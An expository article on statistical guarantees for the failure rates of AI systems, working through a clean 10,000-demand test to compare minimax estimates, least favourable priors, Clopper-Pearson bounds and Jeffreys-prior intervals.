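# Worst-case and average-case guarantees for the failure rates of learned systems

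## What a failure rate is and what a guarantee can cover

The failure rate of a system is the probability that it fails on one occasion of use. Engineers estimate failure rates for reactor controls, aircraft software and, more recently, AI models, often by running the system many times before release and counting the failures. A system fit for release may well pass such a test with no failures, even though its true failure rate is probably above zero. Engineers must then estimate how often the system will fail once people rely on it, without having observed any failures.

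Statistics offers two broad kinds of guarantee about a failure rate. A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the system's failure rate is. An average-case guarantee is right on average over the possible rates, each weighted by how plausible it seemed beforehand. Worst-case guarantees need few assumptions but tend to be pessimistic. Average-case guarantees can use everything an assessor knows about the system, but they go wrong when that knowledge is wrong. The choice matters especially for learned systems because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so reading the design rarely shows where they will fail.

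Suppose an AI assistant has handled 10,000 test demands without a failure, and its developer is about to deploy it and expects it to meet 1,000,000 demands in use. That hundredfold gap is modest compared with gaps in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions a day.

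### Demands, failure rates and beliefs about them

A *demand* is a single use of the system, in which it either fails or does not. The term is common in safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shut-down system, which acts only when another system gets into an unsafe state. For an AI assistant, a demand could be a single question or a long coding session with many tool calls. Either works as long as the assessor uses the same unit for testing and deployment and can judge whether each outcome is a failure.

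The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated distribution. Software does not wear out, and a conventional program is either right or wrong on a given input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness to the inputs, which arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable sequence and occasionally trigger a flaw. Language models usually add randomness by sampling their words, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A prompt with no observed failures may therefore still fail if it is tried more times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this point about several models that showed no failures on a large majority of prompts when each prompt was sampled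 only a few times.

A failure rate depends on the stated distribution from which demands are drawn. The *test distribution* determines which demands appear in the test, and the *deployment distribution* determines which ones the system meets in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that "the reliability of a product" is loose shorthand for its reliability in a particular environment, since the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. Developers can try to make the two distributions more alike. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's replies and has the candidate model write new ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million such conversations from four deployments. This section assumes for now that the assistant's test and deployment distributions match exactly,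 which is a favorable assumption.

Assume also that the demands are *independent trials*, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the next. This assumption is generous too, and it can cause large errors when it is wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second parameter, the probability that one failure follows directly on another. With independent trials, a system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 demands. If instead each failure has a 90% chance of being followed directly by another, their formula gives about a 37% chance of survival, because the failures come in long runs and the test can easily fall between two of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that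 writers of AI tests generate many prompts from a few templates, so 10,000 prompts may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones.

A *prior* is the assessor's probability distribution over the failure rate before taking the test results into account, and a *posterior* is the distribution after. To get the posterior, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. A *loss* is a number that expresses how bad an estimate or decision is when the true rate is p. It need not treat overestimates and underestimates equally. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating very small probabilities and found that the ranking depended on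 the loss. A method that tended to overestimate could rank first when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

### The evidence in a clean test

An assistant with failure rate p gets through one demand with probability 1 − p. With independent trials it gets through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p this is very nearly e^(−np), so it depends on the product np, the average number of failures the test would produce. A rate of 10⁻⁵ (one failure in 100,000 demands) and a test of 10,000 demands give a product of only 0.1. The deployment is a hundred times longer than the test, and subtracting the same formula from one, with n now the length of the deployment, gives the chance of at least one failure there.

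| True failure rate | Chance of a clean test (10,000 demands) | Average failures in deployment (1,000,000 demands) | Chance of at least one failure in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 36.8% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90.5% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.0% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The clean test is strong evidence against the top row, because an assistant that failed once in 1,000 demands would almost never pass it. Further down, the second column changes little while the third falls by a factor of ten at each step. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the assistant passes 90.5% of the time and the developer should expect about ten failures, while at 10⁻⁶ it passes 99.0% of the time and the developer should expect about one.

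Kaur measures the strength of such evidence by the ratio of the two chances, which here is 0.905/0.990, or about 0.91. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. Suppose an assessor began with even odds between the two rates and ruled out all others. After 10,000 clean demands, the probability of the worse rate drops from 50% to 47.8%, and the expected number of failures in deployment drops from 5.5 to 5.3. A single failure in the test would instead have multiplied the odds on the worse rate by about nine, raising its probability from 50% to 90%. To cut the starting odds to a tenth by clean results alone, the developer would need about 256,000 demands without a failure.

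The test has all but excluded the rates that would produce a thousand failures, but it provides very little evidence on whether to expect ten failures or one. If each failure is serious, that may be the difference the developer cares about. Aviation has dealt with the same arithmetic for decades. Littlewood and Strigini work through a requirement of no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Even that leaves roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

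A system may also show no failures in testing for more mundane reasons. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions test inputs that all happened to be easy, and a faulty generator that never produced the kind of input that causes failure. The formula doesn't account for either, because both violate its assumptions.

### Three things that can vary

Before the test, the developer does not know the assistant's failure rate, what results the test will produce, or what users will ask the assistant to do. A guarantee can take the worst case or the average over each of these unknowns separately.

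The parent does not know how error-prone the driver is, and can plan for the worst driver who might hold a licence or for a typical one. For the assistant, the unknown is the failure rate p. Suppose the developer deploys the assistant only if it passes all 10,000 test demands, and the loss is the number of failures in deployment. The expected loss is then the chance of passing times the expected number of failures over a million deployment demands, or (1 − p)^10,000 × 1,000,000p. At a failure rate of 10⁻³ this is only about 0.05, because so bad an assistant hardly ever reaches users. At 10⁻⁶ it is about 1. The worst case is about 37 failures, at a rate between these two, near 10⁻⁴, where the assistant is bad enough to do damage but still passes more than a third of the time. The assessor who gives even odds to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ gets an average loss of about 5 for the same rule.

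An assistant's test results vary by chance even when its failure rate p is fixed, just as a driver may do better on one driving test than on another. No useful guarantee can cover every possible test result, because any assistant with a failure rate below 1 has some chance of a clean test, and a developer who deploys on that result will occasionally deploy a very bad assistant. Statisticians therefore usually settle for limiting how often a procedure errs. Confidence bounds take this form, typically guaranteeing that the procedure errs in at most 5% of tests.

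Finally, the parent does not know which roads the driver will take. Someone who copes well on the way to work may not cope on an icy mountain pass. The failure rate is an average over demands, so it can hide a high failure rate on particular ones. One assistant might fail at random on every kind of demand with probability 10⁻⁵. Another might be flawless except for one request, which makes up one demand in ten million and on which it always fails. The second assistant's average failure rate is a hundred times lower, but its worst-case failure rate is 1, compared with 10⁻⁵ for the first. Both would very probably pass the test. Which of them is preferable depends on whether anyone will deliberately look for the request that makes the second one fail.

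A guarantee can fall between the average demand and the worst one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action, such as building a doomsday device, and a red team, a group of people who try to provoke such a suggestion. The red team's way of generating inputs defines a distribution, so we can ask how likely a catastrophe is under that distribution even if the team never finds a catastrophic input. This probability is still an average, but over demands much more hostile than ordinary users would make.

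### Worst case of what, and when

"Worst-case guarantee" can therefore mean different things, and writers on AI use it in different senses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) are concerned with worst-case performance over inputs, because a shift in the distribution can make a rare bad output much more likely. Jones and colleagues define "worst-query risk" as the highest chance of bad behaviour on any one query in a random sample of a given size. This is also a worst case over demands, but only those in the sample. A statistician who promises that a bound holds in the worst case may well mean that it holds whatever the unknown failure rate is, and be making no claim about hostile users.

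A single guarantee can also be worst-case in some respects and average-case in others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for when to stop testing. The rule bounds the probability that the next demand causes a kind of failure not yet seen. If the test finds no failures, any failure would be new, so this probability is the failure rate. Developers don't need to know the deployment distribution, because the basic guarantee holds for any distribution, including the worst, as long as test demands are drawn from it independently. The guarantee can fail, with a small chosen probability, because of an unlucky test sample. The probability it bounds is an average over future demands.

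Guarantees also differ in timing. A *pre-test guarantee* is a statement about how often a procedure errs, made before its test results are known. A *post-test guarantee* is a statement about a particular system's failure rate, given its test results. The clean-test rule has a pre-test guarantee that fewer than 5 in 100,000 assistants with a failure rate of 10⁻³ or more would pass. If a developer submits only such assistants, almost all of them fail and the guarantee holds, but every assistant that passes still has a failure rate of 10⁻³ or more.

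The figure of 37 failures also applies only before the test is run. It is low partly because it includes the possible tests that a bad assistant would fail, which would keep it off the market. Once this assistant has passed, those other cases offer no protection against it. The worst case over every possible rate is then no use to a developer, since any rate below 1 could have produced the clean result, and a rate close to 1 would mean nearly a million failures. The assessor who gave even odds to rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ can still calculate an expected 5.3 failures, but that figure depends on the prior as much as on the test.

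Salako and Zhao describe a further possibility, in which an assessor can defend a few limited beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻³, but not a complete prior. Infinitely many priors fit such beliefs. The assessor updates each of them on the clean test and reports the least reassuring posterior answer. The result is a post-test guarantee that is worst-case over priors rather than over the failure rate itself.

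## Minimax estimation and the least favourable prior

The developer needs a rule that turns test results into a single estimate of the assistant's failure rate. The obvious rule divides the number of failures, x, by the number of test demands, n, which gives 0 after a test with no failures. Other rules give different estimates, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) sets out a general theory for choosing among them. The worst-case methods that statisticians use today are based on that theory.

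Wald judged a rule only by its *risk function*, which gives, for each true failure rate p, the average loss over the test results that a system with that rate might produce. Under squared-error loss, (x/n − p)², the estimate x/n has risk p(1 − p)/n.

Comparing risk functions rarely identifies a single best rule, because the functions tend to cross. A rule that ignored the test and always gave 0.001 would have zero risk, the lowest possible, for a system whose failure rate was 0.001. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) plots the risk of three rules that each pull x/n toward a different guess. Each rule has the lowest risk when the true rate is near its own guess and does badly when the true rate is far from it.

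A statistician with a prior can average a rule's risk function over it. This average is the rule's *Bayes risk*, and the rule with the lowest Bayes risk is the *Bayes rule* for that prior. Under squared error, the Bayes rule is the posterior mean. If there is no prior, the statistician can compare rules by their maximum risk instead. The *minimax rule* has the lowest maximum risk, which is called the *minimax risk*. Wald considered the minimax rule reasonable, in general, when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

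### A game against nature

Wald described estimation as a zero-sum game between the statistician and a player he called Nature. The statistician chooses a rule and Nature chooses the true failure rate, without either seeing the other's choice. The statistician then loses an amount equal to the risk of that rule at that failure rate, and Nature gains the same amount.

Nature may also choose the failure rate at random, drawing it from a probability distribution that serves as a prior. A statistician who knew this prior would use its Bayes rule, which minimises the average loss. Nature's best choice is therefore the prior for which this minimum, the Bayes risk, is largest, called the *least favourable prior*.

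Treating Nature as an opponent is only a mathematical device here. Wald admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk, and the results below hold whether or not such an opponent is realistic.

The game has a stable solution only if it doesn't matter which player commits first. It does matter in an example of Wald's, where two players each name a positive whole number and the larger number wins. A player who commits first will almost certainly lose, even by choosing at random, because the other can name a number larger than nearly all those the first might draw. John von Neumann had proved that the order makes no difference when both players have finitely many options. A failure rate can take infinitely many values, so Wald had to extend the theorem, which he did for a wide class of statistical problems. In those problems, the minimax risk equals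 the highest Bayes risk that Nature can reach or approach by choosing a prior.

### Why the worst prior leads to the minimax rule

Finding a minimax rule directly would mean comparing the maximum risk of every possible rule. Two short results, which Hoff proves in his notes, often make this unnecessary.

Let M be the minimax risk, and let B(π) be the lowest Bayes risk that any rule can achieve under a prior π. The minimax rule's risk never exceeds M, so its average under π cannot exceed M either. The Bayes rule for π has an average at least as low as the minimax rule's. Hence

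B(π) ≤ M for every prior π.

Now suppose that the Bayes rule for some prior π has the same risk, c, at every failure rate. Its average is then c, so B(π) = c. Its highest risk is also c, and M is the lowest highest risk that any rule can achieve, so M ≤ c. Putting these together gives

M ≤ c = B(π) ≤ M,

which is possible only if all three are equal. The rule is minimax because its highest risk is M. The prior is least favourable because its Bayes risk has reached a ceiling that no prior can exceed. Constant risk is more than the argument needs: the prior only has to put all its weight on failure rates where the rule's risk is at its highest.

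In a test with a single demand, for example, the rule x/n gives 0 after a success and 1 after a failure, and its risk, p(1 − p), peaks at 1/4. Now suppose the prior gives even odds to failure rates of about 0.146 and 0.854. After a success, the probability of the lower rate rises to 0.854, so the posterior mean, which is the Bayes estimate, is 0.854 × 0.146 + 0.146 × 0.854, or 1/4. After a failure it is 3/4. If the system never fails, the estimate is always 1/4, which is off by 1/4, and if it fails half the time, both possible estimates are off by 1/4. The expected squared error is 1/16 at these and all other failure rates. Because this Bayes rule has constant risk, it is minimax, and no rule can guarantee an expected squared error below 1/16.

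The proof uses the least favourable prior to show that a lower guarantee is impossible. The prior doesn't have to describe a real population of systems to serve this purpose, so it doesn't matter that nobody would believe every system fails either 14.6% or 85.4% of the time.

### When no single prior is the worst

Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, call Wald's method "completely satisfactory" when the minimax estimate is the Bayes rule for some prior. In some problems no such prior exists. Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity that could be any real number, with normally distributed noise of known size. The average of the measurements has the same risk, v, whatever the true value. That suggests it is minimax, but the average is not the Bayes rule for any prior, because any prior pulls the estimate toward the values it makes more probable.

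The way out is to use a sequence of priors. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ² has a Bayes risk of

1/(1/v + 1/τ²).

If v is 1, this is 0.5 for τ² = 1, about 0.91 for τ² = 10 and about 0.99 for τ² = 100. It approaches 1 as the prior widens but never reaches it. Each of these values is at most M, by the first result above, so M is at least 1. M is also at most 1, because the plain average has a risk of 1 everywhere. M is therefore 1, and the plain average is minimax. Statisticians call the sequence of ever wider priors least favourable, although no single prior in the sequence is least favourable.

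The minimax criterion can also fail to distinguish between rules. If the laboratory does not know the size of the noise and cannot bound it, every rule has an infinite highest risk, so every rule is minimax, as Hoff points out. He suggests dividing the squared error by the noise variance, which makes the highest risk finite. The choice of loss has a similar influence on failure rates, as shown below.

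### Zero failures in 10,000 demands

A single least favourable prior exists for estimating a failure rate under squared error. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, derived explicit minimax estimates for several problems with this loss, and estimating a failure rate has become the standard textbook case.

The derivation uses *Beta priors*. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Under squared error its Bayes rule is (x + a)/(n + a + b), so it works like a record of a earlier failures and b earlier successes added to the test. The risk of this rule is

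[np(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)²] / (n + a + b)².

The first term in the brackets comes from the luck of the test and the second from the pull of the prior. If we multiply out the brackets, p² appears with the coefficient (a + b)² − n, and p with the coefficient n − 2a(a + b). Both coefficients are zero when a and b each equal √n/2. The risk is then 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every failure rate. By the second result above, the least favourable prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), and the minimax estimate is

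(x + √n/2)/(n + √n).

For the assistant, n is 10,000 and √n is 100, so the prior is Beta(50, 50), equivalent to 100 imaginary demands of which 50 failed. With no failures in the test, the estimate is 50/10,100, or about 0.00495. That is roughly one failure in 200 demands, or about 4,950 failures over the million demands of deployment.

This minimax estimate is strange because the test result all but excludes it. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.00495 would get through 10,000 demands without a failure about three times in 10²² attempts.

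The reason is the prior, which puts most of its weight where estimation is hardest. Under squared error, that is around a failure rate of 1/2, where the number of failures in a test varies most. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and less than 10⁻¹²⁰ on failure rates below one in 1,000. The weight does not depend on how dangerous an assistant is. The most dangerous assistants, with failure rates near 1, get as little weight as nearly perfect ones, because squared error is the same whichever outcome we label a failure. If the assistant had failed on all 10,000 demands, the same rule would have given an estimate of about 0.995, which is more optimistic than the data.

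The table compares the two rules by their typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error.

| True failure rate | Typical error of x/n | Typical error of the minimax rule | Minimax error relative to x/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00500 | 0.00495 | 0.99 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00300 | 0.00495 | 1.7 times |
| 10⁻² | 0.00099 | 0.00495 | 5 times |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00032 | 0.00495 | 16 times |
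| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00010 | 0.00495 | 50 times |

The minimax rule reduces the worst typical error by 1%, and it beats x/n only for failure rates between about 0.43 and 0.57. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, its typical error is about 50 times larger than that of x/n, and its expected squared error about 2,450 times larger. A developer preparing to release an assistant would hardly accept that trade, since an assistant that failed on half its demands would never have reached that stage. TU Berlin's *Minimax Estimation* lists choosing minimax here as a common mistake, because even rough prior information will usually produce a better rule for the problems that actually come up.

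One remedy is to keep the minimax criterion and narrow the range of failure rates it covers. Suppose the developer can rule out, on other grounds, any rate above 1%. Within that range, the typical error of x/n never exceeds about 0.001, so the typical error of the minimax rule for the range can't either. An assistant that never fails always produces a clean test, so any rule's error for that assistant equals its estimate after a clean test. The new minimax estimate after a clean test must therefore be at most about 0.001, a fifth of the old 0.00495. Most of the old estimate came from guarding against failure rates the developer had already ruled out. TU Berlin describes a similar effect for a normal mean confined to an interval. When the interval is narrow, the least favourable prior puts its weight on the two ends, and the minimax risk falls toward zero as the ends move together.

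Suppose the developer graded each demand from 0 for harmless to 1 for disastrous, instead of marking it pass or fail, and wanted to estimate the average grade. Hoff shows that the same formula is still minimax, with the total of the grades in place of x. For a given average, grades vary most when they are all either 0 or 1, so the pass-or-fail case is the hardest to estimate. Ten thousand grades of 0 would again give an estimate of 0.00495.

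### The same test under other losses

Squared error penalises a miss of 0.001 equally at every failure rate. This seems wrong for rare failures, because the difference between 0.500 and 0.501 hardly matters, while 0.0011 is eleven times 0.0001. One correction is to divide the squared error by p(1 − p). A miss of 0.001 is then penalised about 2,500 times more at a true rate of 10⁻⁴ than at 1/2.

Under this loss, the risk of x/n is 1/n at every failure rate between 0 and 1. Hoff observes that x/n is also the Bayes rule for the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). By the same argument, x/n is minimax and the uniform prior is least favourable.

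After the clean test, the minimax estimate is now 0. Under this prior and loss, any estimate above 0 has infinite expected loss, because very small failure rates are still plausible and the divisor p(1 − p) approaches 0 as the failure rate does. Under the new loss, the earlier minimax rule's risk grows without limit as the failure rate approaches 0, because its squared error stays at the same level while the divisor shrinks.

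The developer has applied worst-case reasoning twice to one clean test, forecasting 4,950 failures the first time and none the second. Both estimates are minimax, but few safety engineers would call the forecast of no failures cautious.

*Logarithmic loss* leads to a third answer. The developer states a probability of failure before each demand, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0 has an infinite loss if a failure follows, so x/n is useless here. Even someone who knew the true failure rate would have some loss, because the outcomes are random. Statisticians therefore subtract this unavoidable loss and call the expected remainder the *expected regret*.

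The least favourable prior for expected regret is approximately *Jeffreys' prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible results change as p changes. For a single demand the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). It has more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior because failure rates there are easier to tell apart. For example, distinguishing 0.001 from 0.002 takes far fewer demands than distinguishing 0.500 from 0.501. After x failures in n demands, the forecast is (x + 1/2)/(n + 1). For the clean test this is about 0.00005, which corresponds to about 50 failures in deployment.

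Barron and Clarke (1995), in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*, proved the general result behind this, which holds in the limit of ever larger tests. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, explain that the original analysis covers a fixed range of parameter values that stays away from the boundary. For a failure rate, the range might run from 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶, but it cannot include 0 or change as the test grows. A test of 10,000 demands is very short for that range, since an assistant with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would produce only 0.01 failures in it on average.

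The approximation in the proof also breaks down when the observed fraction of failures lies at or very near the boundary, which is exactly where a clean test puts it. We can work out the size of the effect. For a failure rate, the large-sample formula for the minimax expected regret is

½ ln(n/2πe) + ln π,

or about 4.3 for 10,000 demands. For an assistant that never fails, the regret of forecasts from Jeffreys' prior is about ½ ln(πn), or 5.2. The difference of about 0.85 does not go away in longer tests. Takeuchi and Barron describe how to repair the prior by adding a little weight near the ends of the range. For a failure rate, part of that added weight goes to nearly perfect systems, so making this prior better in the worst case means taking very safe systems more seriously. After a clean test, then, 5 in 100,000 comes from a prior that is close to least favourable without quite being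 so.

| Loss | Least favourable prior for n = 10,000 | Its weight below 10⁻³ | Estimate after a clean test | Predicted failures in 1,000,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Beta(50, 50) | less than 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00495 | 4,950 |
| Squared error divided by p(1 − p) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic loss | Beta(1/2, 1/2), approximately | 2% | 0.00005 | 50 |

The estimate depends on the loss as well as the prior. With plain squared error, the uniform prior in the second row would give an estimate of 1/10,002, or about 0.0001, after the same clean test. An assessor who uses a least favourable prior with a loss other than the one it was derived for no longer has the worst-case guarantee.

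### What the theorem promises about an estimate

A minimax rule limits the expected loss at every true failure rate. For squared error and 10,000 demands, the expected loss is about 0.0000245 whatever the assistant's failure rate. This is a pre-test guarantee, and it applies only to the loss used in the calculation.

Squared error is the same for overestimates and underestimates of equal size, so the guarantee does not determine whether an estimate is too high or too low. The minimax rule always pulls toward 1/2. After a clean test, this gives an estimate of 0.00495, which looks safely high, but for a system that fails on 90% of its demands, the estimate is below the true rate in about nine tests out of ten. The forecast from Jeffreys' prior can also be too low at rates that matter for deployment. If an assistant with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ passes the test, the forecast is half the true rate,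 and the developer would expect 50 failures instead of 100.

A developer who wants a figure that the true failure rate seldom exceeds has to choose a loss that reflects this. Wald shows how to do so when the statistician reports an interval instead of a single estimate. The loss is 0 if the interval contains the true value and 1 if it does not, so the risk at each failure rate is the probability that the interval does not contain it.

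## Upper confidence bounds and the priors that match them

With Wald's loss, the risk of an upper bound is the chance that it is below the true failure rate. A developer could bring this risk to zero by reporting a bound of 1 after every test, but that bound would be useless. The practical problem is to find a bound that is as low as possible while keeping the risk to 5% or less at every failure rate. Clopper and Pearson published a solution in 1934, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes it as by far the most widely used method of its kind.

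### From a clean test to a bound

The assessor goes through the possible failure rates and rejects each one at which a system would produce as few failures as the test did, or fewer, less than 5% of the time. The bound is the point above which the assessor rejects every rate. For x failures in n demands, it is the value U that solves

Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to x and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k demands out of n. After a clean test only the first term is left, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and

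U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the assistant, the bound is about 0.0003, which corresponds to an average of 300 failures over the million demands of deployment. One failure in the test would have raised the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n.

The 5% figure is a convention, and the bound depends heavily on it. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) applies the same formula to loans that borrowers almost always repay. If one of 1,000 borrowers defaults, the upper bound on the default rate is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. Britain's financial regulator required banks to use such a bound but let each bank choose the confidence level. For the assistant, the bound would be 0.00007 at 50% confidence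 and 0.00046 at 99%.

### Why the bound holds at every failure rate

For a given true failure rate, *coverage* is the probability that the computed bound is at least that rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound has coverage of at least 95% at every true failure rate.

Let p be the true failure rate. The bound is too low only when the assessor has rejected p, which happens when a system with rate p would have less than a 5% chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer. Let x* be the largest number of failures that leads to this rejection. The bound is then too low exactly when the test produces x* failures or fewer, which has a probability below 5% by the choice of x*. If no such number exists, the bound is never too low. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the mirror image of this proof for a lower bound on the reliability of AI agents. Neither proof requires a large sample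 or any assumption about which rates are plausible.

Coverage is usually above 95%, because the number of failures is a whole number. For an assistant with a failure rate below 0.0003, coverage is 100%, since even a test with no failures gives a bound of 0.0003. Just above that rate, a test with no failures gives a bound that is too low, and coverage falls to 95%. As the failure rate rises, such tests become rarer and coverage climbs to about 99%. At 0.00047, a test with one failure also begins to give too low a bound, so coverage drops to 95% again, and the pattern repeats at higher failure rates.

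The guarantee depends on the demands being independent. If failures come in long runs, as in Salako and Zhao's model, the bound of 0.0003 would be too low at least 37% of the time for an assistant that fails once in 1,000 demands.

An upper confidence bound is a pre-test guarantee. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. A Bayesian's 95% confidence is instead the probability, given the test results, that the failure rate is within the bound.

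The two can differ a lot. Suppose developers submit 1,000 assistants, of which 980 have a failure rate of 0.0005 and 20 have a rate of one in a million. Each of the 980 has about a 4% chance of receiving a bound that is too low, and the other 20 have no such chance, so the guarantee holds. About 6.6 of the worse assistants and 19.8 of the better ones should pass without a failure. About a quarter of the assistants that pass without a failure therefore have a failure rate above the bound of 0.0003.

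### The prior that gives the same bound

One prior makes the two kinds of confidence agree numerically. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), which in the notation for Beta priors is Beta(1, 0). After x failures in n demands, Bayes' theorem gives a density proportional to

pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹.

Tasche proves that the 95th percentile of this posterior equals the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound whenever the system succeeds at least once. If a test has no failures in n trials, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds u is (1 − u)ⁿ. This is also the chance that a system with failure rate u would pass all n trials, so setting either probability to 0.05 gives the same bound.

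Beta(1, 0) is *improper*, meaning that its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. It gives rates between 0 and p a weight of −ln(1 − p). Rates below 0.001 have a total weight of about 0.001. Rates from 0.9 to 0.99 have a weight of 2.3, as do rates from 0.99 to 0.999, and each further tenfold reduction in 1 − p adds another 2.3.

A proper prior close to it is Beta(1, 0.001). An assessor with this prior is 99.3% sure that the assistant fails on more than 999 demands in 1,000. After 10,000 clean demands, the same assessor is 95% sure that the assistant fails on fewer than three in 10,000, so this extreme prior reproduces a worst-case guarantee.

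After a clean test, however, the prior's concentration of weight near 1 has little effect on the bound. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), lacks that concentration, and its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), the exact bound for a test with one more clean demand. For the assistant, the bounds from the two priors differ by about three parts in 100 million. Ten thousand successes rule out rates near 1 so thoroughly that the prior weight there no longer matters. Tasche, who calls Beta(1, 0) a conservative prior, also finds that it shifts the estimates only moderately.

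The infinite weight is needed for the guarantee to hold at failure rates near 1, though nobody would release such a system. If a system failed on all 10,000 demands, the uniform prior would give a bound of about 0.999995. For a system that always fails, that bound is too low in every test, so its coverage is zero. Under Beta(1, 0), the posterior after 10,000 failures still has infinite weight next to 1, which forces the bound up to 1.

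No single beta prior reproduces both the upper bound and a lower bound with the same guarantee. Thulin's formula for the lower bound corresponds to a Beta(0, 1) prior, which puts infinite weight near 0.

### Minimum coverage and average coverage

Jeffreys' prior, which is approximately least favourable for logarithmic loss, gives a noticeably smaller upper bound because it puts more weight near 0. After n trials with no failures, its 95% upper bound is about 1.92/n.

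| Prior | 95% bound after 10,000 clean demands | Average failures in 1,000,000 demands at that rate | Coverage just above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 0), same as Clopper-Pearson | 0.00030 | 300 | 95% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.00030 | 300 | just under 95% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 0.00019 | 192 | 85% |

An assistant with a failure rate just above 0.000192 passes the test about 14.7% of the time, and whenever it passes, Jeffreys' bound is below its true failure rate. Coverage rises back to 95% at a rate of 0.0003 and reaches 98% before dropping again, to about 90%, near 0.00039.

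Many statisticians accept such dips. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, want coverage close to 95%, sometimes a little above or below. They call the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on at least 95% everywhere. For samples of up to 40, they recommend Jeffreys' interval or Edwin Wilson's, whose average coverage is in both cases very close to 95%.

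The textbook 95% interval can be a poor approximation when failures are rare. It takes the observed failure rate, x/n, and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors. At a true rate of 0.005, its coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. If a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes every positive failure rate.

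Bayesian bounds have their own average guarantee. Given any test result, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below the bound is 95%, so averaging over the results and the prior also gives 95%. Hofer and Held (2022) use this property in their comparison of eleven intervals, *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*. If systems had failure rates drawn from Jeffreys' prior, Jeffreys' bound would be too low for exactly 5% of them.

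Brown and colleagues weight all rates from 0 to 1 equally when they average coverage. This is reasonable for a general-purpose method, but it gives little weight to the low rates that a developer about to release an assistant mostly cares about. Rates below 0.001 make up only a thousandth of the range, so a bound that was too low for every one of them would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point of average coverage.

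Hofer and Held find that the best interval depends on how the true rates are weighted. They score each interval by its width plus a penalty proportional to how far it misses the true rate. Wilson's interval and the one from the uniform prior score best when all rates have equal weight, while Jeffreys' interval scores best when rates near 0 and 1 have more weight.

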